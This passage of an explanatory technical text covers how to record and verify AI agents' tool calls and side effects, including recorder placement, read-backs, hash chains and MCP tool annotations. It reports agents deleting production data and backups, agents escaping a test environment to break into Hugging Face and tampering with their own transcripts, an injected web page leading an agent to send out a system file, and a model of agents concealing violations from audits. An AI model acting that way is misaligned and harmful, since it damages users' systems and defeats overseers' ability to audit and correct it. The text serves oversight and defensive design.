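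Better instructions help. When Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `FAILED` before answering, dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. When Zhu and colleagues required separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next step, false claims of success fell to 0.8%. Operators have good reason to copy both, since they take almost no effort to add.

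Neither would have prevented the second refund on order 4417. The 20 refunds the model received were intact, so it could honestly have written `OK`. Even a careful summary is limited by the output the model was shown. The shop should keep the sentence "No earlier refund exists", because it explains why the agent paid, but store it as the model's statement, alongside the identifier of the `list_refunds` call, so that a reader can compare it with all 60 refunds.

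## Side effects: establishing what changed in the outside world

Even a complete result shows only what the payment service returned. To learn whether 120 euros left the shop's account and what else the call caused, someone has to check the payment service and the systems connected to it. The obvious way is to compare S, the state before the call, with S′, the state after it. This works well as long as nobody else changes anything in between.

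### The state without the call

The side effect of a call is the difference between the target system's state after the call and the state it would have had at the same moment without the call. Nobody can observe that second state in a live system, so a before-and-after comparison uses the state before the call instead.

Suppose the shop has 8,450 euros with the payment service. The agent refunds 120 euros and the result is "ok". In the same two seconds, another customer pays the shop 60 euros. The payment service also has a trigger (a rule that starts an action automatically) that emails the customer after each refund. The email goes out three seconds after the refund, when the agent has already moved on to the ticket.

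| Reading | Balance | Balance without the refund | Emails | Emails without the refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:06, before `create_refund` | 8,450 | 8,450 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:14:08, after `create_refund` | 8,390 | 8,510 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:14:11, after `update_ticket` | 8,390 | 8,510 | 1 | 0 |

The last row correctly shows that the refund call cost the shop 120 euros and caused one email. Comparing the first two readings gives a loss of 60 euros and no email. A recorder that compares readings before and after each call would also wrongly attribute the email to `update_ticket`, because the email appeared during that call.

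Individual entries are more reliable than totals. The payment service's transaction list contains a sale of 60 euros and a refund of 120, and the refund's reference number matches the one in the result. If the email carries the same number, the operator can link it to the call too. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) ask more generally that an agent's commitments in the outside world stay traceable to the internal state that authorised them.

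*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) examines the choice of baseline, the state with which to compare the present one, for agents trained in simulated worlds. The paper uses "side effect" only for unwanted disruptions, such as a vase that the agent breaks on its way across a room, whereas in a log the refund that the customer asked for counts as well. If the baseline is the starting state, anything that would have happened anyway counts as the agent's doing. Comparing with the state that would exist if the agent had never acted gives the effect of the whole run, and comparing with the state that would exist if it had skipped only its last action gives the effect of one call. For example, an agent that creates a temporary file and later deletes it has changed nothing over the whole run, but each of the two calls had a side effect.

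Krakovna and colleagues also explain why late effects get attributed to the wrong call. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact right afterwards. By the time it falls off and breaks, the agent has taken other steps, and the baseline for those steps already includes the broken vase. Their solution is to let the world run on without further actions, both with and without the original action, and compare the two versions over time. This requires a simulator, because a shop, for example, can't run its live payment service twice. Even in a simulator, doing nothing can lead to many different outcomes, so *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) compares samples of outcomes with and without the agent.

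Under this definition, if a colleague would have made the same refund a minute later, the agent's call makes almost no difference after that minute, even though the customer got the money through it. A record should therefore describe the change as it was when it happened and list later consequences separately, each with its own time.

### Reading the changed item back

The cheapest check is a read-back, in which the harness asks the target system for the item that should have changed. For order 4417 it works like this:

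1. Before the call, the harness notes what has to be true afterwards: a refund exists, it belongs to the right payment, and its amount is 12000 cents.
2. The harness makes the call and keeps the refund's reference number.
3. It requests the refund with that number, using a call that only reads.
4. It compares every field and stores the outcome with the time of the reading.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues insist on comparing all the fields, because a check that an invoice merely exists would also accept a half-written one. Their check can return true, false or unknown. It needs "unknown" because many services keep several copies of their data, and a read straight after a change may reach a copy that hasn't been updated. The harness can wait and read again, but failing to find a refund at 10:14:08 doesn't prove that the refund failed.

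Reading the state back before retrying reduces repeated actions but doesn't eliminate them. In a simulation with frequent faults, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues found that agents repeated an action in 72% of runs on one task when they retried without checking, and in 20% when they read the state back first. Each figure comes from only 25 runs.

*Verify by Doing* (2026) sensibly advises evaluators interpreting such checks to claim only the effects that someone observed. A successful return does not prove that every requested consequence occurred, and a lack of access to the final state does not prove failure. If the agent was supposed to send a message and the evaluator finds a draft, the evaluator can confirm only that the draft exists.

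Agents can also benefit from reading the state back. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), doing so cut incorrect final claims by 0.28 on average across 144 matched pairs of runs. One GPT model gained nothing because its final reports were already cautious. Its operator would still want the reading in the log as evidence that doesn't depend on what the model reports.

A read-back can miss changes that nobody thought to check for. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) uses two terms from the theory of program specifications to distinguish the postcondition, that the requested change happened, from the frame condition, that nothing else changed. A read-back of one item tests only the postcondition.

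Abrich tested whether duplicated actions would be caught in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. One task is to send payment requests to the coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, which created a fourth request and an extra notification, and the benchmark's tests still passed because they matched each request to a coworker but didn't count the requests. Abrich found the same gap in a task about a music queue. Adding one count check per task type caught all six planted duplicates. Abrich wrote these errors by hand, so we can't infer from them how often agents make such errors. But in AppWorld's own baseline runs, 29 failed runs made the same payment-request call twice.

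### Old values, new values and counts

To test the frame condition, a recorder needs a list of everything that changed. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) collected such lists from ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage support cases, equipment and staff accounts. Their test system had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows that react to changes. Each entry records the table, column, old value and new value.

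In one example from Gupta and colleagues, an update to a single support case produced 88 entries in four tables, 78 for newly created values and 10 for modified ones. Besides the case itself, the update changed tables for deadlines and performance measurements. The full count is higher because they left out internal system tables, in which some actions caused hundreds more changes.

The old value matters because the call may overwrite the only copy. A reader who sees only "status: closed" can't tell whether the agent closed the ticket or found it already closed. If the target system doesn't provide old values, the harness can read the item before and after the call, but another writer may change it between the two reads. If the system numbers each item's versions, the harness can detect that extra change because the version number rises by two instead of one.

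A recorder that keeps both values and change counts can catch mistakes that either would miss alone. Abrich's independent check of AppWorld used counters that go up whenever a call adds, changes or removes a row. These counters catch a repeated write that leaves every value as it was, but they miss a refund to the wrong customer, because the count is still correct.

Evidence of a change also has to remain available after the action that caused it. WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks on ServiceNow, checks whether an agent filled in form fields it wasn't asked to fill. The check relied on a marker stored in the web page, but submitting the form loaded a new page without the marker. When the check ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Abrich could confirm the extra values only by reading the saved records separately. An agent that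 deletes a log file during a cleanup creates the same problem if that file held the only record of the agent's changes.

### Comparing and snapshotting files

To detect file changes, the recorder can list every file in a folder with a hash of its contents, before and after the call. Files missing from the second list were deleted, files that appear only in the second list are new, and files whose hashes differ were modified. The comparison covers changes made by any program, including shell commands and scripts, but it doesn't identify which program made them. It also misses files that the call created and deleted before the second list was made.

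Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, go further and keep the contents. They built AgentRewind so that an agent can return to an earlier state, but its records are also useful to an investigator. It stores snapshots of the agent's working folder as Git commits, which are saved versions of its contents, and keeps them in a separate repository outside the folder. It makes one commit for every model call and every tool call. The record of a tool call then names the commit before it and the commit after it, with a summary of the differences. With invented values, the entry looks roughly like this:

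```
call_12   bash   exit code 0
before    commit a1b2...
after     commit c3d4...
changed   yes:   modified config/prices.yaml
```

AgentRewind takes the second snapshot when the next step begins and assumes that everything the call changed is on disk by then. If a process keeps running in the background, its later changes end up in the record of the next step. That step is often a model call, which can't change files by itself, so a changed file in its record is a sign that a leftover process, or someone else, was writing to the folder.

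Zhuang and colleagues list other gaps in the snapshots. The snapshots leave out caches, build folders, files with secrets and the internal data of any Git repository in the folder. AgentRewind copies that Git data separately for repositories in subfolders, but not for one at the top level. In the deletion of 48,000 files, the script also harmed the project's Git history, and AgentRewind would have missed that damage if the history was at the top level. A snapshot also covers only the folder that the operator chose. In the same incident, a snapshot of the mirror would have missed the files deleted in the live project if it didn't follow the mirror's links.

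Some products record less than this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can back up files before changing them, but according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, the backups cover only changes made with its file-editing tools. They omit changes and deletions made with shell commands such as `rm -rf`, and they normally omit edits from other sessions running at the same time. An investigator therefore can't treat them as a full list of changes.

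A research setup can avoid many of these difficulties by controlling the environment. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduces TRACE, a framework for experiments on how an agent's tools, instructions and memories affect its behaviour. Each run gets its own process and a new temporary folder. TRACE logs requests to the model, tool calls and changes to files in that folder, and it hides the logging program from the agent. Because no other run shares the folder, comparing its contents before and after a run comes close to showing the true side effect. In Hagar's own experiment, the two tools returned stored search results and pages without using the network, so there were no remote effects for this comparison to miss.

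The shop's agent has no such protection, because its most important effects occur in other companies' systems. *Planarian* (2026) argues that software for managing an agent's state has to cover local and remote state and keep both consistent with what the agent has in its context. A file snapshot can't capture a refund or an email, so the operator needs read-backs or logs from the systems that handled them.

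### Can a reader infer the effects?

All this checking costs time, storage and access rights, so it is fair to ask whether the arguments and the result might be enough. If a log says that the agent requested a refund of 12000 cents and the service returned "ok", most people would conclude that the shop refunded 120 euros, and they would usually be right. The inference depends on five premises:

1. The log contains what the target system actually received, with all names resolved.
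2. The result correctly reports whether the system carried out the request.
3. The reader knows what the system does with such a request.
4. The reader knows what was there before.
5. The reader can work out everything that the change sets off.

An operator can make the premise about arguments true by recording resolved values. The premise about results fails whenever a reply is lost or a request only partly succeeds. In those cases, the harness can often detect the uncertainty and read the state back.

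It can be hard to know what the system does with a call. In April 2026 an agent working for the startup PocketOS deleted a storage volume at its hosting provider, Railway, with a call named `volumeDelete`. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that this call took effect immediately, while a deletion made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since given the call the same 48-hour delay. A logged `volumeDelete` call therefore means an immediate deletion if it was made before that change, and a delayed one if it was made after.

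The PocketOS case also shows why the state before a call matters. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the volume held both the live database and its backups, so one call removed both. A reader who knew only that the agent had deleted a volume would not know that the backups were on it. Railway later recovered the database.

The premise about further consequences is the weakest, and Gupta and colleagues tested it directly. They gave three leading models from late 2025 a series of calls and asked them to list the resulting changes. On average, only 18 to 22% of the entries in either the predicted or the true list appeared in both. The models predicted the whole list correctly in 5 to 9% of cases. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still have to guess rules they haven't been shown.

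In another test, four models looked for the step at which a series of calls had broken a company rule by triggering a hidden workflow. For example, giving a user one more device could lower that user's security clearance, which made the system take other devices away. The models found the exact violation in 4 to 6% of cases when they had only the calls and their results, and in 24 to 42% when they also had the old and new values. The same models were tested in both conditions, so most of the difference must come from what the results left out.

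Inferring the calls from the changes they made doesn't work well either. When Gupta and colleagues gave models the changes and asked for the calls, the models named the right tool about 80% of the time but got the whole call right in only 18 to 28% of cases. A list of effects therefore can't replace a record of the arguments.

Arguments and results are enough in one setting, where the operator has a copy of the starting state and the tools always behave the same way. Anyone can then run the recorded calls again and see what changes. Abrich did this with AppWorld by resetting its database before each run. The replay was necessary because the effect of a call wasn't obvious from its text. When Abrich repeated the last write in 16 types of task, the repeat caused additional writes in 5 of them.

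For most calls in a live system, a reader will have to rely on inference for at least some of the effects. The record should therefore say how the operator knows about each one. For the refund, it could look like this:

```
call_01   create_refund   result: ok
refund    none -> 12000 cents, order 4417   read back at 10:14:08
balance   8,450 -> 8,390 euros              includes a sale of 60 euros
email     sent at 10:14:10                  linked by refund number
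bank      not checked
```

The last line matters if the customer calls a week later to say the money hasn't arrived. Without it, the shop's staff might take "ok" to mean the bank had paid, which nobody had checked.

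## Where the recorder sits and what it can see

The evidence about order 4417 came partly from the harness and partly from the payment service. A log's contents depend on the position of the recorder, the component that writes the log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, separates recorders built into the agent's own software from boundary recorders, which intercept the agent's traffic outside that software. Built-in recorders have direct access to details such as the model's messages, while boundary recorders require no change to the agent's software.

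### Five positions

| Recorder | What it captures | What it misses | Could the agent alter the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | The model's account of what it did and why | Whatever the model overlooked or left out | Yes, because it writes the record |
| The harness | Arguments, approvals, results and the text shown to the model | What a script does once it is running | Yes, if the agent's commands can reach the log |
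| A gateway between agent and tools | Requests and replies that pass through it, including those it refuses | Local files and traffic that takes another route | Only by gaining control of the gateway |
| The operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections made on one machine | The task, and effects on other machines | Only with administrator rights on that machine |
| The target system | Requests that arrived and the changes they made there | The task, and effects elsewhere | Only if the agent's account there can edit the log |

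In the faulty-batch example, these records can differ greatly if the agent's refund program contacts the payment service directly. The agent's own record might be the sentence "All fifty customers have their money back". The harness logs one call, with the program's text and printed output. The operating system logs a Python process connecting to the payment service, perhaps only once, because one connection can carry many requests. It doesn't log the amounts, because the program encrypts them before they leave the machine. Only the payment service has a separate entry for each of the fifty refunds, with its amount. But if the shop's staff use the same account, those entries may not show which refunds were the agent's.

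A gateway would also have logged all fifty requests if the program had to go through it. The shop can enforce this by blocking direct connections to the payment service and storing the account's secret key only in the gateway.

A gateway can refuse calls as well as record them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should check every call when the agent makes it, instead of granting broad permission at the start. This check requires the operation and its arguments, the identity of the person the agent is acting for, what that person allowed, and the source of the content that prompted the call. A gateway that only forwards web requests doesn't have the last three, so the harness has to send them. The gateway can then record, for example, the authority for a refund along with its amount.

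The safety of the harness's log depends on where it is stored. On a developer's laptop, the harness and the agent's commands often run under the same user account, so a careless cleanup command can delete the log. The risk is much smaller if the commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which they can't reach the harness.

### System calls and the task behind them

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, and each request to the kernel is a system call. On Linux, `execve` starts a program, `openat2` opens a file and `connect` opens a network connection. A recorder that traces system calls can follow an agent's shell commands, its scripts and any programs those scripts start, because all of them use the same kernel.

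Kernel events are hard to interpret because they don't show what the agent was asked to do. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to find and fix a bug in a login module. In the kernel, this task appears as a long series of opened files, a compiler starting and some tests running, with no mention of a bug. The paper calls this the semantic gap. A harmless script and a malicious one can produce very similar events, and the instructions that would tell them apart are in the conversation with the model.

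AgentSight is a recorder that tries to close the gap by collecting both. It uses eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the kernel, which first verifies that they will finish and won't corrupt its memory. AgentSight works in four steps:

1. It attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL. There it copies the messages between the agent and the model while they are still readable.
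2. It records new processes and selected system calls, and discards events that don't come from the agent or from programs the agent started.
3. It links each model reply to the events that followed. It looks for processes descended from the agent, for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both.
4. It gives the combined trace to a second language model, which judges whether the actions fit the task.

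In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. On three programming tasks, the recorder slowed the agent by 0.4% to 4.9%, though Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the recorder and three times without it.

The paper also states that the three kinds of link "definitively establish causal relationships", which is too strong. A job that the agent schedules for the next morning falls outside the time window, and it doesn't descend from the agent's process because the system's scheduler starts it. A file name that a script computes won't appear in the model's reply. The paper presents three case studies but doesn't measure how often the links are wrong.

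System calls also leave out details that an investigator may want. A call that opens a file for writing doesn't include what the program then writes. The paths in a call are the ones the program supplied, before the kernel follows any links, so the recorder has to log the resolved paths separately. When an agent works through a browser, it's hard to tell from the kernel's events which button it clicked, so these agents also need a screen recording.

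### Joining two records

To combine records from different positions, the shop needs an identifier that appears in all of them. The harness can create one for each execution and attach it to the request, and the gateway and the payment service can store it if they have a field for it. With invented values, the joined record of a refund might look like this:

```
harness    exec_317   create_refund   12000   timeout
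gateway    exec_317   create_refund   12000   sent 10:14:07
gateway    exec_317   create_refund   12000   sent 10:14:10
payments   exec_317   refund re_81    12000   created 10:14:07
payments   exec_317   refund re_82    12000   created 10:14:10
```

The harness's line alone suggests that the customer got nothing. The other four show that the tool's code sent the request twice and that the customer got 240 euros. Other mismatches have other likely causes:

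| Mismatch | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| The harness has an entry, the payment service has none | The request never arrived, the tool reported a success that didn't happen, or the service is slow to update its list |
| The payment service has a refund, the harness has no entry | A script or a person used the account directly, or the harness lost its entry |
| The amounts differ | The tool's code or the gateway changed the amount on the way |

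A mismatch between the harness's record and the gateway's needs explaining, but it doesn't show which record is wrong. Agreement can also mislead, since the two will always match if the gateway copies its entries from the harness instead of reading the traffic.

The identifier is also easy to lose. A program that contacts the payment service directly won't pass it on unless someone wrote the program to do so. Handoffs between agents cause the same problem, as when the support agent asks an accounting agent to make the refund. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that planning and deliberation are then spread over several agents' contexts, so no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning. Each agent has to pass the identifier with the request, or the shop will have two complete logs and no reliable way to connect them.

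### Should the recorder be independent of the agent?

Zheng and colleagues argue for recording from outside the agent's software. Agent frameworks change often, so a recorder built into one needs constant updates. It also records only actions taken through the tools it covers, and an agent can bypass those tools with a single shell command. The kernel and the network change far more slowly, and the agent can't avoid using them.

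Recording from outside the harness also protects the record against ordinary bugs. When Joshi's harness wrongly reported a command as aborted, a recorder in the operating system would have shown the process still running.

An independent recorder, however, lacks context. The payment service can confirm a refund of 120 euros on order 4417, but it has no copy of the customer's complaint, the supervisor's approval or the list of earlier refunds that the model saw. Nobody can tell from its entry alone whether the refund was correct. AgentSight's design reflects this limitation, since it collects the model's messages as well as the kernel's events.

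Those messages can suggest why the agent made a refund, but they don't prove it, because they are only the model's account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it acts on.

Most operators will therefore want the harness's log and at least one record from outside it. For a support agent that can only issue refunds and update tickets, the payment service's transaction list is probably enough as the outside record. An agent with shell access can do far more on its own machine, so system-call tracing is worth the extra data. In both cases the harness should send each entry promptly to storage where it can add entries but not change them.

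An auditor who distrusts the shop will also worry that it could alter the logs from the harness, the gateway and the operating system, since it runs all three. The payment service's list is the only one of the five records that neither the agent nor the shop controls.

### What hash chains and signatures prove

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, which makes later changes detectable. But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash, so the operator has to keep a recent hash somewhere else, for example with an outside auditor. That copy also reveals whether someone has removed entries it covers from the end of the log.

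The recorder uses a secret key to add a digital signature to each entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry hasn't changed since. This helps only if the agent can't get the secret key, because otherwise it could sign entries of its own.

Both methods prove that an entry hasn't changed since the recorder wrote or signed it. They don't prove that the entry was true or that every action was recorded. If a script makes fifty refunds without going through the harness, the harness's log can be correctly chained and signed yet contain none of them. An auditor has to compare the log with a second record to find the missing refunds.

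### The records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both from August, describe the records that investigators had. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

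OpenAI's response began on July 19 with an alert from a boundary recorder, a security tool that had detected unusual activity in the infrastructure. Hugging Face was already investigating a break-in of its own. The two companies had no common identifier for the agents' actions, but they connected the cases on July 20 by matching other evidence. OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and the name of an OpenAI server and an account at an outside service appeared in both investigations.

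OpenAI says its present system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, but it supports the argument that infrastructure records alone aren't enough.

METR received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure directly. The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR therefore reconstructed those times and tested its method on 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved.

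Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the test environment had wiped recent entries. The transcripts alone were not enough to estimate how much was missing, so METR drew 100 messages at random from the separate copy and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

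METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which a recorded tool call did not match what had run. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but its automated search missed some, and METR says more successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the recorder stored them.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict this, stating that none of the manipulation attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two reports may refer to different logs, or OpenAI may not count small tests of this kind, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

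OpenAI copied the messages on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially changed the messages but couldn't rule it out.

### When audits encourage concealment

Some agents had tried to manipulate the records these investigators used. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Gans and Holden (2026) model an agent that expects an audit and can hide what it did. They predict that stronger auditing deters some violations and leads the agents that still break the rules to hide their violations better. The share of remaining violations that auditors catch can therefore fall as audits become more frequent.

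In a simplified version of the model, an agent gains g from a violation and can spend k on hiding it. The developer audits a fraction p of all runs. An audit detects the violation with probability d, which is lower the better the agent hides it, and detection costs the agent a sanction S. For an AI agent, the gain and the sanction are points in the objective that the developer trains it to pursue. The expected payoff of a violation is

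g − k − p · d · S

and the agent obeys the rule if this is zero or less for every way of hiding. The developer therefore needs an audit rate of at least (g − k) / (d · S), calculated for the method of hiding that makes this number largest.

Take an agent with a gain of 10 and a sanction of 1,000, both invented, and suppose it has one way to hide the violation:

| | Not hidden | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
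| Cost of hiding | 0 | 4 |
| Chance that an audit detects it | 50% | 1% |
| Payoff at an audit rate of 0.5% | 7.5 | 5.95 |
| Payoff at an audit rate of 10% | −40 | 5 |

The developer catches one violation in 400 at the lower audit rate, where the agent breaks the rule openly, but one in 1,000 at the higher rate, where the agent hides the violation. The higher rate would still deter an agent with a gain of only 3, which would break the rule at the lower rate. To deter the agent with a gain of 10, the developer would have to audit 60% of all runs.

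If the agent could erase all the evidence for the same cost of 4, d would be zero, and neither more audits nor a larger sanction would deter it. The developer would then have to make evidence harder to erase, raise the cost of hiding, or reduce the gain, for instance by giving credit to an agent that stops when a task is impossible.

Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't find out beforehand whether it will be audited, and the sanction can exceed the loss of the task's reward. In their reading of the Hugging Face incident, the evidence of the main violation survived, but the size of the sanction and the timing of the audit choice didn't meet the other two conditions.

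This result is theoretical and assumes an agent that weighs gains against sanctions. Gans and Holden caution that a sanction on paper need not change how an AI agent ranks its options. Still, the model gives a reason to prefer recorders that the agent can't reach, since they keep the chance of detection high however much effort the agent puts into hiding.

It also suggests where to place them. One way to conceal a step in the model is to route it through a part of the system with weaker logging. A shop creates such a route if it installs a carefully protected gateway but leaves direct connections to the payment service open. It should close those connections before relying on the gateway's log.

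## Telling read-only calls from calls that change something

A recorder that captures every call will log many more look-ups than refunds. Before the agent pays anything on order 4417, it reads the complaint, the order, the payment and the list of earlier refunds. Operators tend to let the agent make such reads without approval, retry them freely if they fail, and keep less of them in the log, all of which is safe only if the calls really are read-only.

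A read-only call leaves the target system's relevant state unchanged, while a state-changing call has, or may have, a side effect. The definition is limited to relevant state because almost every call changes something. For example, a call to `list_refunds` is read-only even if the payment service adds a line to its access log, counts the request against an hourly limit and updates the time at which the shop last used its key.

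### Read-only with respect to what?

The definition becomes exact once someone names the part of the state they care about, here called R. A call is read-only with respect to R if, whatever state the system starts in, R is the same after the call as it would have been without it.

The classification has to consider every possible starting state, because a call that can change something doesn't always do so. For example, a call to delete a file that doesn't exist changes nothing, but it would have deleted the file if the file had been there. The log should record separately that the call was state-changing and that it had no side effect.

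Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Endpoints*, choose the internal state of a web service as R. They label each operation READ or WRITE, and only a WRITE may change that state. For the shop, R would include at least money, orders, tickets and messages. It may also need to include the hourly request limit, because an agent stuck in a loop could use up the limit with thousands of look-ups and cause the next refund to fail.

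Opening an email can change the mailbox, even though most people would call it a read-only action. The text of the message stays the same, but many mail programs mark it as read. If the shop's staff work through only the unread messages, nobody will answer the customer who sent it. IMAP, a common protocol for fetching mail, has one form of the fetch command that marks the message as read and another that doesn't. A log entry with only "fetched message 88" doesn't show which form the agent used.

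`SELECT` is the SQL command for reading data, but a `SELECT` query can call a function stored in the database, and that function can change data. For example, `SELECT close_ticket(4417)` looks like a read but may close a ticket. A reader needs the function's code to classify the call.

A web request can leak private data even if it is read-only with respect to the shop's systems. Suppose the agent opens a page on an outside site, and the URL it requests contains a customer's name and home address. The site's owner can then read both in the server's log. The shop therefore needs a second label for each call, recording whether it can send data outside the company.

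Shell commands don't fall into fixed read-only and state-changing classes. `find . -name "*.tmp"` lists temporary files, but the same command with `-delete` at the end removes them. Whether `python cleanup.py` changes anything depends on what the script does.

### Four ways to classify a call

| Basis | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | `get_order` always counts as a read | Tools that accept commands, queries or whole programs |
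| The arguments | A query without a writing command counts as a read | Stored functions, scripts and variables |
| The permission | The agent's database account has no right to write | Effects that the permission doesn't cover, such as data sent to an outside site |
| The observed effect | Nothing changed during the call | The answer comes too late to stop the call, and the next call may behave differently |

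An account's permissions are the most dependable basis for telling whether a call was read-only, because the target system enforces them. If the account can't change orders, no query sent through it can change one. Write access is much weaker evidence that a call changed something, because it shows only that the call could have. The shop can get around this by giving the agent a second account that can only read, and sending every look-up through it. The account in the log entry then shows what the call could have changed. Some services offer this restriction as a setting. GitHub has a read-only mode for its agent tools, and according to Model Context Protocol (2026), about 17% of users turn it on.

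In Liu and colleagues' system, an agent submits a small program that labels every call READ or WRITE, and the system compares each label with the one the service declares for that operation. If the program crashes partway and the system runs a repaired version, it sends the reads again but returns the stored outcome for writes that have already finished. If both the agent and the service had mislabelled a finished write as READ, it would pass the comparison and happen again in the repaired run.

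Observed effects can expose that kind of mistake. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as providing weather forecasts. Its code also saves the requested city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A file comparison could reveal the saved history, but only a recorder that watches the network would catch the report to the analytics service.

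### The Model Context Protocol's annotations

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application in which the agent runs, the host, calls them through a client. Since March 2025 the author of a server has been able to attach four true-or-false annotations to each tool:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Possible use |
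|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the request for approval |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Treat the output as untrusted |

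A client should assume that a tool without annotations may change things, destroy data, have a further effect each time a call is repeated, and contact external systems. The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that aren't read-only.

All four are hints because the server's author writes them and nobody has to check them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, point out that MCP doesn't enforce agreement between a tool's documented behaviour and its code. A malicious author can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. During the design, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers kept the annotations and left each client to decide how far to trust a server. Model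 Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the protocol's own programming library, is stricter and advises clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

Even an accurate annotation is coarse, because it applies to the whole tool regardless of the arguments. A shell tool gets the same label for listing files as for deleting them. A working group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS and Anthropic, among others, is considering annotations on individual responses and annotations computed at run time, either of which could give each call its own label.

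### How often annotations are missing or wrong

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no annotations. The tools came from 195 servers, which were all that Afsar managed to start out of 400 locally installed servers drawn at random from the protocol's official registry. Each server that had tools annotated either all of them or none, so an operator can quickly see which servers need attention.

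*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on remote servers, of which only 26.0% had no annotations. But one publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in every annotation field on each. Without that publisher, 47.2% of the remaining tools had no annotations.

A tool may also carry a label that nobody chose for it. In the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools, the default settings are the reverse of the protocol's. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults* sets read-only to true and destructive to false, with a comment that gives database queries as the reason. A tool that writes will be mislabelled unless someone overrides these defaults.

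Wrong annotations are harder to count, because the researcher has to compare each one with the code. The closest measure is in *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry. It used language models to identify tools that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, and paired these tools with popular hosts. In 5.4% of the pairs, the tool was annotated as read-only or non-destructive and its server did not request confirmation. The share was the same for every set of hosts, so this was true of about one destructive tool in twenty. The share rose to at least 10.6% when the study added destructive tools that its search program had missed.

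Some of these annotations may be right. Two people checked 60 of the models' labels and disagreed about destructiveness in five cases, and each time the models had labelled a reversible or harmless action destructive. The figure also combines two kinds of error. A tool wrongly annotated as non-destructive still counts as a write and is recorded as one. Only a wrong "read-only" annotation would lead the recorder to log less detail, and Yao and colleagues don't report that error separately.

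Shi and colleagues compared the code of 19,200 tools with the tools' written descriptions instead of their annotations. The code and description did not match for 9.93% of the tools. In about a quarter of those, or about 2.5% of all the tools, the main problem was an undeclared side effect, such as a changed file permission, data sent to an outside server or heavy use of computing power. The true figure is probably higher. A language model made the comparisons, and when people checked 200 tools that it had passed, they found five mismatches. At that rate, it would have missed several hundred more across the whole collection.

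### How AWS records reads and writes

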